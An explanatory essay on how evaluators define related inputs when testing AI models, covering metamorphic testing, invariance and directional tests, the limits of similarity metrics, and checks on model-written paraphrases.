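# Defining which inputs count as related when checking a model's behavior

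## What a test on related inputs is

To learn how an AI model behaves in general, evaluators often ask it several connected questions and compare the answers. A single answer shows only what the model did once, on one wording of one question, but comparing it with answers to connected questions gives some evidence of what produced it. Evaluators may reword the original question, change one fact in it, ask something that follows logically from it, or have another model write follow-ups. The reasoning behind these tests comes from software testing and is older than today's language models.

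Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether eagles can fly. The model answers "yes" and explains that all birds can fly. The evaluator then asks whether penguins can fly. This example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which studies whether explanations help people predict a model's other answers.

The model's "yes" about eagles is correct, but it is consistent with many rules. The model may assume that every bird can fly, or it may have learned a fact about eagles in particular and produced the explanation afterwards. The penguin question can distinguish between these two possibilities. If the model answers "yes", it is wrong, and the mistake in its explanation also affects its other answers. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins but contradicts its explanation, which therefore does not describe how it answers questions about birds.

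An evaluator must know that penguins cannot fly to mark "yes" as false, but only needs to know that penguins are birds to spot the contradiction. An evaluator who doesn't know whether penguins fly could therefore still catch a model that contradicts itself, but would miss the error if the model wrongly answered "yes" both times.

Some terms will recur. The target model is the model under test. The original question is the seed input, each connected question is a neighbor, and the set of all inputs that the evaluator treats as connected to the seed is its neighborhood. A relation is the rule that fixes which inputs are neighbors and how the correct outputs on them must be connected. (Software testers speak of source inputs and follow-up inputs where this terminology has seeds and neighbors.)

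### When nobody knows the right answer

A test oracle is a procedure for determining whether behavior is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The simplest oracle is an answer key. The test oracle problem arises when no key exists or when making one takes too much work. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, because confirming that a route is the shortest may require comparing it with every other route.

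Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that their outputs shift with small changes of phrasing and that their failures can be sparse, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model, far more than people can label. Many prompts also have several acceptable answers, and labelers may disagree about which answers are correct. Code is easier to check because it can be compiled and run against tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, call the problem "particularly severe" for open-ended text.

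Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an answer key. They started from a slightly different problem, which is that testers usually set aside a test once the program passes it, although its input and output still hold information. Metamorphic testing builds new inputs from old ones. The tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output, runs the program on both versions, and compares the two outputs.

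Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain the idea with the sine function. A program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people can tell by looking whether that is right. But for every x,

sin(π − x) = sin x,

because the angles x and π − x are mirror images on the unit circle and have the same height. So the tester computes π − 12, which is about −8.8584, and runs the program on that. A correct program returns −0.5365 again, up to rounding. If this one returns −0.4121, the tester still doesn't know the sine of 12, but does know that the program has a fault.

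This check would catch a program that computes the cosine by mistake, because it returns 0.8439 for 12 and −0.8439 for π − 12. It would miss a program that adds 0.1 to every correct sine, which returns −0.4365 both times. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, exposes that fault because the program returns 0.6365 for −12 instead of the required 0.4365. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations.

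More relations therefore help, but they need to differ from one another. In a review also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) report an experiment on six conventional programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. This is encouraging for programs with exact specifications, but it may not hold for language, where few relations are exact.

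### The general form, and what a failure proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general form with two conditions, P and Q. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the correct outputs on them, which nobody needs to know. A relation then has the form

if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

P specifies which inputs are related, and Q specifies how their correct outputs are related. In the sine example, P is x₂ = π − x₁ and Q is y₁ = y₂. The test replaces the correct outputs with the target model's actual outputs, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and checks whether Q still holds. A relation in this sense must involve at least two inputs. The rule that sin x lies between −1 and 1 is worth checking, but it does not qualify because it concerns one input at a time.

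A violation, where P holds for the inputs but Q does not hold for the outputs, proves that at least one output is incorrect. If every output were correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ, and Q would hold because P does. The violation doesn't show which outputs are incorrect, and all of them may be.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that the sentence neither followed from the other nor conflicted with it. On a paraphrase of the same input, it answered "entailment", meaning that the sentence did follow. One of the two answers had to be wrong, and a person had to read the text to find out which. "Neutral" was correct because nothing in the text showed that the man it described was performing, and he could have been playing at home.

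Passing a test supports no matching conclusion. Q is a necessary condition of correctness and not a sufficient one, and wrong outputs can satisfy it together. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran about 560,000 groups of related inputs through three models from 2023 and 2024, using datasets that already had labeled answers for the seed inputs. The rates say little about current models, but the pattern bears on the method:

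| Seed output, by the label | Relation held | Relation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 53% of groups | about 11% |
| Incorrect | about 27% | about 10% |

In the groups where the seed output was wrong, the relation failed only a little over a quarter of the time. A model that gets the seed wrong often gets the neighbor wrong in the same way. In the 11% in the top row, the seed output was correct, so any real error was in the neighbor, for which the dataset had no label. The shares are rough, partly because some labels listed only one answer where several were acceptable.

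The proof works only if P holds of the inputs, P implies Q, and the evaluator compares the outputs correctly. Trigonometry meets these conditions without extra work, but in language they can fail. One relation that Cho and colleagues used was that a misspelling should not change the answer, and their software turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A different answer to that question is no evidence of a fault. When the researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand, about 62% were real faults, and bad transformations of the input were the most common cause of false alarms. A neighbor is valid if it really stands in the stated relation to the seed, and the proof works only for valid neighbors.

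Language models can also give different outputs to the same input, so a violation may be an accident of sampling. Cho and colleagues reran every failing group until each had ten runs. About 62% of the groups failed in six or more runs, and 28% failed in all ten, so chance alone does not explain most violations. But repeated failure is a poor sign that a violation is real, because a question garbled by a bad transformation is garbled on every run. Of the false alarms that came from bad transformations, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

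### Invariance tests, directional tests and logical constraints

Q can be any condition on the outputs, and evaluators find it useful to group tests by the type of condition. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) named two of these types in *Beyond Accuracy*.

In an invariance test, the output should stay the same for all the related inputs. In one published example, a tweet asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. The evaluator replaces "Cuba" with "Canada", and a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive or negative a text is, should give both versions the same rating.

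In a directional test, the output should change in a stated way, or at least not move the other way. For example, the evaluator adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline. The sentiment rating may fall, or stay the same if it was already at the bottom, but it should not become more positive.

A logical constraint connects the answers to questions that may differ in substance. Fluri and colleagues applied such constraints to chess engines and to forecasts by language models. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The constraint applies even if both numbers are wrong. A constraint can also involve more than two inputs. If question A means the same as question B, and A means the same as question C, then B and C must mean the same too.

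All three kinds fit the P-and-Q form, and the borders between them are loose, since sameness is itself a simple constraint. In practice, they differ in what the evaluator has to know. For an invariance test, the evaluator must be confident that an edit is irrelevant to the answer. For a directional test, they must know which way the edit pushes the answer. For a logical constraint, they must know how the truth of one answer bears on the truth of another.

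The kind of test depends on the task as well as the edit. In the sentiment task, changing a place name should leave the output unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues also swapped place names in a task where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if "Turkey" replaces "England" in the second question only, the model must answer that they are not.

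The penguin question is a logical constraint that the evaluator built from the model's explanation, which is an output. The standard definition allows neighbors to be built from outputs. In the route-finding case, a tester can pick a stop on the returned route, ask for the shortest route to that stop and the shortest route onward from it, and check that the two lengths add up to the original length. The tester needs the first output to write these two neighbors.

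### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues built these ideas into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models on any task. Researchers had already tested particular behaviors, such as robustness to typing errors, one at a time. CheckList arranges such tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names, and the columns are three types of test: invariance, directional and minimum functionality. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."

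That column can catch a failure that the other two miss. A classifier that returned "neutral" for every text would pass the Cuba test and the "You are lame." test because its output never changes, but it would fail on "I despised that aircraft."

Tests with CheckList revealed faults in commercial products. In November 2019, Google's sentiment service changed its rating in 20.8% of the place-name swaps, and its rating became more positive in 34.6% of the cases where the evaluators had added a negative phrase. The evaluators counted only changes greater than 0.1. Those systems are long out of date, but customers were already relying on them at the time. A Microsoft team that spent about five hours with CheckList also found previously unknown bugs in its own sentiment service, which it had tested extensively.

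In a separate experiment with 18 practitioners, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. For lack of time, though, the researchers had everyone write only minimum functionality tests. The result therefore supports the list of capabilities and the templates for writing cases, but it doesn't bear on the tests that use related inputs, which are the invariance and directional tests. Ribeiro and colleagues also interpreted passes cautiously. When the commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral, the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

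Later work applied the scheme to large language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits for these models, and Cho and colleagues collected 191 distinct relations for language tasks from 44 papers. The most common requirement among these relations is that the outputs be equivalent.

Whoever builds such a test must choose which inputs count as neighbors of the seed and what should hold across the outputs. These choices have to be judged together. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with "The movie is good." and "The movie is excellent.", and require the same label for both. That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the model returns a score on a fine scale, "excellent" should score higher than "good", and a test that required equal scores would count the correct behavior as a fault.

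## Whether a similarity measure can decide which inputs are related

Choosing neighbors would be much easier if a formula could do it. An evaluator would pick a distance d, which gives every pair of inputs a number for how different they are, and a radius ε. The neighborhood of a seed x would then contain every input x′ for which

d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Several existing measures give a distance between inputs. For images, an evaluator can count the pixels that differ or take the largest change to any one pixel. For patient records, they can count the entries that differ. For text, they can count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes and that tend to be close together for texts with similar meanings. None of these measures requires thinking about the task. If one worked, the same definition would serve every task with that type of input, and a computer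 could search all the inputs within a chosen distance or even prove things about them.

The argument against using a similarity measure to decide which inputs are related is that things are similar only in some respect, and the task determines which respect matters. Two tasks can therefore need distance measures that contradict each other. Even for a single task, building a distance measure that makes no mistakes is as hard as solving the task.

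### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued for the first step in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport check-in desk may notice the shape and color of the luggage, but the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about its ownership and destination. In another, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

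Counting all the properties that two things share cannot replace choosing a respect in which to compare them, because Goodman showed that this count is the same for every pair. By this count, a glass of water is as similar to a pilot as it is to another glass of water. Goodman treated a property as a class of things, so that having the property means belonging to the class. In a world of n things, any two of them belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out.

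If we exclude most of these classes as arbitrary and count only the important ones as properties, we have to make the original choice again, because importance depends on the purpose. A formal measure can give each feature a weight that varies with the context, but someone has to supply the weights.

Goodman applied the point to experiments too. Whether a second trial repeats the first depends on the theory the experimenter is testing. Likewise, an evaluator can't say whether a second question to a model repeats the first without saying what the test is meant to find out.

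No single distance measure can work for every task, because two tasks can require opposite rankings of the same variants. For example, the seed "The flight to Cuba was good" might have one variant that replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" and another that replaces "good" with "bad". If the task is to rate sentiment, the "Canada" variant must count as closer to the seed, because its correct rating is the same. If the task is to name the destination, the "bad" variant must count as closer, because the destination is still Cuba.

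### Why a perfect distance is as hard as the task

An evaluator might accept this and use a different distance for each task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what that would take. They studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for x, and let O(x) be the true label, which in practice is what people call the input. Start from an x that the classifier gets right and change it slightly to x*. The classifier can then fail in two ways:

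- In a sensitivity error, the true label stays the same but the classifier's label changes: O(x*) = O(x), but f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an invariance error, the true label changes but the classifier's label stays the same: O(x*) ≠ O(x), but f(x*) = f(x).

An invariance test checks for sensitivity errors, and it works only if changing the input leaves the true label the same. Researchers who define neighborhoods by distance usually assume this for every change smaller than ε. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. If ε is large enough to allow that change, the test passes a classifier that still outputs "3" and fails one that correctly outputs "5".

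A distance that never caused this problem would have to be aligned with the task. Tramèr and colleagues define alignment as follows. For any input x, any x₁ with the same true label as x, and any x₂ with a different one,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A distance can decide which inputs are related only if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. If this fails for some x, the distance is misaligned and no radius around x is right, because some x₂ with a different label is at least as close to x as some x₁ with the same label. A radius small enough to exclude x₂ also excludes x₁, so the test misses any error on x₁. If the radius includes x₂, the test wrongly requires the model to give x₂ the same label as x.

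Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right. The proof shows how to build each one easily from the other. Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits can keep one labeled image of each of the ten digits, measure a new image's distance to all ten, and return the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 7, the stored 7 has the same true label and the other nine don't, so by definition the stored 7 is nearest. This procedure never makes a mistake, so the distance already contained everything needed to read digits. In the other direction, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when the classifier gives two inputs the same label and to 1 when it doesn't.

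The lemma allows for an aligned distance, but it shows that an evaluator who had one could produce an answer key, and testing on related inputs was meant to make a key unnecessary. The definition of alignment is also very strict, because it covers every input and every pair of labels. A distance can fail it and still be harmless at a small enough radius around many seeds. Experiments are needed to determine how much harm misalignment does in practice.

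### A certified classifier that disagreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist fairly large pixel changes. Another team had built a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it would return the correct label under any change that moved no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

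To look for invariance errors within that radius, the researchers wrote a program to make 100 edited images. For each one, it took a test image, found a similar image of a different digit, and moved the pixels of the first toward the second as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 randomly chosen test images by hand. Forty people then labeled samples of the edited images, mixed with unedited ones. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

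The classifier mostly kept its original labels, doing so on 96% of the automated edits. But it agreed with the people on only 60% of those edits according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the radius included images of other digits, which the classifier was therefore guaranteed to label incorrectly.

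Training models to keep their answers steady made this kind of error more common. The researchers also made edits that changed only a limited number of pixels. When an edit changed the label people gave, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new label 80% of the time, while five classifiers built to resist small changes agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), describes a simple way this can happen. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white will ignore most small changes, but rounding can also make a 1 and a 4 identical even when they look quite different to a person.

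Small black-and-white digits are an unusually simple case, and the percentages don't carry over to other tasks, but the misalignment does. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total amount as spreading random noise over the whole picture, yet the noisy goldfinch looks untouched. A radius that includes the noisy goldfinch therefore also includes the pineapple.

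### A metric that someone has to supply

Research on fairness had already met this problem. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). For every two people x and y, it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. For example, if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This works like an invariance test with degrees, in which the outputs may differ more as the inputs differ more.

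The condition doesn't constrain a model until someone specifies the distance measure d. If d puts applicants from different postcodes far apart, a lender can treat them very differently and still comply. Dwork and colleagues wanted a metric made for the specific task, public and open to revision, rather than a general formula. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They called justifying access to such a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

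This is a good example for evaluators, who also make a judgment when they decide which differences should matter. Other people can dispute that judgment if the evaluators publish their rule, but an unexplained similarity threshold makes it hard to see.

### Related for whom?

So far, "related" has meant that the task connects the correct answers to two inputs. Only this meaning supports the proof that a violated relation reveals an error. But two inputs can also be related by what people expect or by how the model processes them, and evaluators have reasons to care about both.

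People's expectations matter because people decide where to use a model. Someone who sees it solve a college physics problem may trust it with elementary mathematics. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. Let b(x | f) be a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and let b(x | x′, f) be the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question x′. The change is

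Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

If Δ is not zero, the person treats the two questions as related.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments in an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise it. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates, and drew most of the later pairs from its suggestions.

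They also tested whether embeddings could predict which pairs people would treat as related. They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair that changed a belief above a random pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A predictor using general-purpose embeddings scored 0.68. A much simpler one, which used only whether the first answer was correct and whether the two questions came from the same task, scored 0.69. BERT trained on the survey data scored 0.81. People's sense of relatedness is therefore predictable, but a ready-made measure of text similarity didn't capture it.

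Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 best matched expectations of the eight models if people were assumed to use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but it came last if they were assumed to demand 99% confidence. The last-place result is weak evidence, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the study used BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. Individual failures are easier to interpret. For instance, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players' positions in one soccer puzzle but failed on another with almost identical wording.

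Later experiments found that people also connect tasks that have little in common. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When a participant's belief in its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This is compatible with the earlier survey, where beliefs rarely changed, because participants in that survey saw only one answer to one question. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so a failure on something easy for a person lowers their opinion of the system's overall ability more than it should. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that researchers,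 too, may expect a model's performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would when its answers resemble people's on one task.

An evaluator can use people's expectations of a model to choose what to test, since a model does the most damage when it fails where people trust it, but can't use them to grade answers. If a model solves a physics problem and fails at simple arithmetic, the failure surprises people, but the evaluator still has to check the arithmetic to know that the answer is wrong.

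### What the model treats as similar

Two inputs are related by the model's own processing if the model handles them the same way, so that its behavior on one predicts its behavior on the other. One could try to judge this from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how much these representations depend on meaning and how much on wording.

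They used groups of three sentences. An illustration would be:

- Anchor: "A black dog chases a white cat."
- Paraphrase: "A dark-colored hound is running after a pale cat."
- Distractor: "A white dog chases a black cat."

The distractor uses exactly the same words as the anchor, so a measure that counts shared words would score the two as identical. A representation passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers checked this at every layer of several Llama and Gemma models and of two embedding models.

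Shared wording distorted the distances in every layer, though less in later ones. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed only a name or other entity. They did poorly when it changed an attribute, such as a color or size, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. An evaluator often needs to detect these changes, because such a small edit can reverse the correct answer. Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore, a common measure that uses embeddings to compare texts. In 64% of cases, it rated a text that reused much of the document's wording but wasn't a summary at least as highly as a correct summary.

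Representations are only indirect evidence of behavior, since a model can represent two sentences similarly and still answer them differently. In one experiment that did look at outputs, researchers altered a model's weights to change a single fact and then gave it prompts about other facts. The model's top prediction changed on about 57% of the prompts worded like the edited one and on 49% of those worded differently. Wording therefore affected which predictions changed, but only modestly, and the edit spread widely in both groups.

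Another way to find out what a model treats as related is to check which of its answers predict one another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a belief from some of a model's responses and uses it to predict the rest, such as predicting decisions from answers to questions about probability. This explained 60–90% of the variation in responses for highly capable models, and much less for less capable ones. A probability question and a decision may share few words, so a distance based on wording would miss such a connection.

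Defining the neighborhood for an invariance test by what the model treats as similar would be a mistake. The model would pass automatically, because the evaluator would have chosen inputs on which its answers agree. It is more useful to compare the model's groupings with the task's. The model can make a sensitivity error by treating two inputs differently when the task treats them as related, or an invariance error by treating them as the same when the task does not.

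### Whether a few sound relations are enough

A practical evaluator may object that testing doesn't require a distance that classifies every pair of inputs correctly. A few sound relations are enough, meaning rules that produce only related inputs, even if they miss most of them. For example, the rule sin(π − x) = sin x doesn't cover most pairs of numbers, but it still catches faults in programs that compute sine.

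The reply is right about finding faults, because Lemma 4 concerns a distance that settles every case, and recognizing some related pairs can be far easier than answering the questions. A person can see that two questions about an obscure river mean the same thing without knowing how long the river is. Tramèr and colleagues themselves relied on sound relations to build their edits. They assumed that a digit keeps its label when rotated by up to 20 degrees or shifted by up to 6 pixels, and they had people check the results.

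Checking whether a transformation produces a related input takes work, because the answer depends on the task. Rotating an image by 20 degrees leaves most digits recognizable as the same digit, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

The reply is much weaker when an evaluator wants to conclude from passed tests that a model is reliable. Invariance tests can't detect invariance errors, in which the model's answer stays the same when it should change, so the set also needs some relations under which the correct answer changes. Even then, the tests cover only the inputs that the relations produce. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) makes a similar compromise in fairness research. It proposes asking experts to score a small sample of pairs instead of supplying a complete metric. No method can guarantee fairness for all pairs from such a sample, so the paper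 proves a weaker guarantee.

Training a model on the relations used to test it is also risky. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against even very small pixel changes, below 0.1, left models more prone to invariance errors than ordinary training did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the models agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

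Distances are still useful for finding candidates. The program that exposed the certified classifier's flaw used pixel distance to search for images close to the seed but belonging to a different class. People then decided what each edited image showed.

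## Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Asking the same question in other words is the closest text equivalent to turning a handwritten digit by a few degrees, which changes the image but not the digit. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that "carry the same meaning" but can use different words and structures. Testing needs a weaker condition that depends on the task. A paraphrase of a seed is a rewording that keeps everything that affects the correct answer. Tone, emphasis and what the wording reveals about the writer can vary as long as the answer doesn't depend on them, even though full sameness of meaning would include them.

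Two of Wahle's examples are "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". If the owner wants to know whether a clinic treats dogs, either sentence is enough. If the owner wants to know how much medicine to give, the breed matters, because a chihuahua weighs much less than most dogs.

Two questions can have the same answer without being paraphrases. "Paris" answers both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?", but a model that gets only one right may not know the other fact. *POSIX* (2024), an index of how sensitive a model is to prompt wording, uses "intent-preserving" variations. This is close to the definition here, though the evaluator has to infer the intent.

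### When a good answer should change

The definition is easy to apply when the answer is a number or a name. It gets harder when the answer is a whole reply:

- **Politeness.** Adding "please" to a question about the boiling point of ethanol doesn't change the temperature. But if the model handles customer complaints, a furious message may call for an apology that a calm one doesn't.
- **Emphasis.** "Was it Ana who sent the report on Monday?" and "Was it on Monday that Ana sent the report?" can share the answer "no". A helpful reply to the first names the person who did send it, and a helpful reply to the second gives the right day.
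- **Reading level.** "Why does the moon change shape?" and "What accounts for the lunar phases?" concern the same cause, but the first may come from a child.
- **Implied expertise.** "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" sounds like a patient, and "Is concurrent use of ibuprofen and warfarin contraindicated?" sounds like a clinician. Both need to hear about the risk of bleeding, but they need different advice on what to do next.

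In each case, part of a good answer stays fixed, such as the temperature or the bleeding risk, and the rest may change. The evaluator should require only the fixed part to match, because requiring identical replies would penalize a model for adapting to its reader.

Published paraphrases sometimes come close to changing a prompt's meaning. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked ten current models to "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet" and counted how many of ten biological features differed from those of Earth animals. It then tested five handwritten rewordings. When one of these asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", every model's score rose, and the average went from 4.1 to 6.5. But "organism" also covers plants and microbes, which have no legs or heads, so part of the rise may come from models correctly answering a different request.

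That explanation doesn't cover every case. "Envision a creature found on an alien world" seems to ask for the same thing as the original, yet the models ranked quite differently under the two wordings, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean the same order). The researchers called two wordings stable if the correlation was at least 0.9 and the models' scores differed by no more than one point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs was stable. Each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, so chance may explain some of the instability.

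### Four ways to write paraphrases

Writing variants by hand gives the evaluator the most control, but it is slow. *AlienBench* could use handwritten variants because it had only one prompt to reword.

Rule-based substitution is faster, but it can change the meaning. In another of Wahle's examples, replacing "bank" with "financial institute" works for "I deposited money in the bank" but not for "The boat is tied up on the bank". One way to reduce this risk is to change only the instruction around an item. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for models that grade text, using instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They covered 880 items with only 40 pairs of instructions, few enough for one person to read them all.

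Even a set this small can contain mistakes. In an earlier version, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less consistent than it was. The researchers now check automatically that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and don't reverse their meaning. They acknowledge that passing this check doesn't prove the two instructions require the same judgment. Reading difficulty also still differs by up to 3.7 school grades within a pair.

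A third method controls the kind of linguistic change. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) trained a model to make 26 types of change, such as replacing words or altering grammar, and applied each to the prompts for 120 tasks to see which types affected five open models. Vocabulary changes gave the largest median gain in performance (1.26%), followed by syntax changes (1.19%). Across all types, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%.

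Some individual effects were larger than these medians. Changes to word forms raised the summarization score of one large model by 23.6% and lowered that of a small one by 16.4%. But some of the changes were not the meaning-preserving paraphrases that testing requires. One replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the permitted answers, so a model may do better because it has more information.

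The fourth method is to have a language model rewrite each input. This can produce hundreds of thousands of paraphrases, but the evaluator then needs a way to find the bad ones.

### Checking model-written paraphrases

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, describe such a check in detail. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which the same event affects a person or animal at little risk and an object at greater risk. In one, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor. The model says which it would deal with first. The researchers wanted to know how often models choose the person or animal, and whether the rate depends on wording. They proceeded as follows:

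1. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote one new version of each prompt. It had to keep the facts, the numbers, the order of the two options and which side would wait. It could not add hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option.
2. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, compared each rewrite with the original without seeing each other's verdict. They judged four things separately: whether the meaning was the same, whether the task constraints survived, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed.
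3. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any criterion or gave an invalid verdict. They repaired nothing and ignored the target models' answers when deciding what to keep. This left 262 prompts.
4. The researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes of meaning.

The fourth criterion matters because near copies would make almost any model look stable. The researchers dropped rewrites instead of repairing them, and did so without looking at the target models' answers, which kept them from steering the set toward a result. Dropping rewrites can also remove the prompts that are hardest to reword, but here the loss was only 8%, and the remaining prompts covered all 34 of the benchmark's physical scenarios.

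The manual check found no errors, but if the 50 were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. A strict reader might also question the accepted rewrite of the spaniel prompt, which replaced "deal with" with "attend to". "Attend to" can also mean looking after someone, so the rewrite could lean slightly toward the dog.

Li and colleagues gave each paraphrase to four models four times and compared the answers with those they already had for the originals. The table shows how often each model chose the person or animal:

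| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the researchers detected no effect of rewording. But the intervals also allow for real effects, especially for Jev, where a drop of 20 points would fit the data. For the other three models, different judges labeled the answers to the originals and to the paraphrases, which could hide a small shift or create one. A model's overall rate would also stay the same if it switched from the dog to the painting on some prompts and did the reverse on as many others.

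### Rewording whole benchmarks

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded questions on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, leaving out 31 that it refused to reword. They tested 34 models, most of them small by current standards.

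Accuracy usually fell on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, one did better, and five stayed within the normal range of variation. Average accuracy on the original questions was about 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally, and the researchers report an average of 0.54 on the paraphrases. The two averages may weight the benchmarks differently, so the difference between them only roughly measures the drop.

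The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is partly because the models' average accuracy on the original questions varied widely, from 0.24 to 0.87. The result is therefore little evidence of whether two closely matched models would keep their order.

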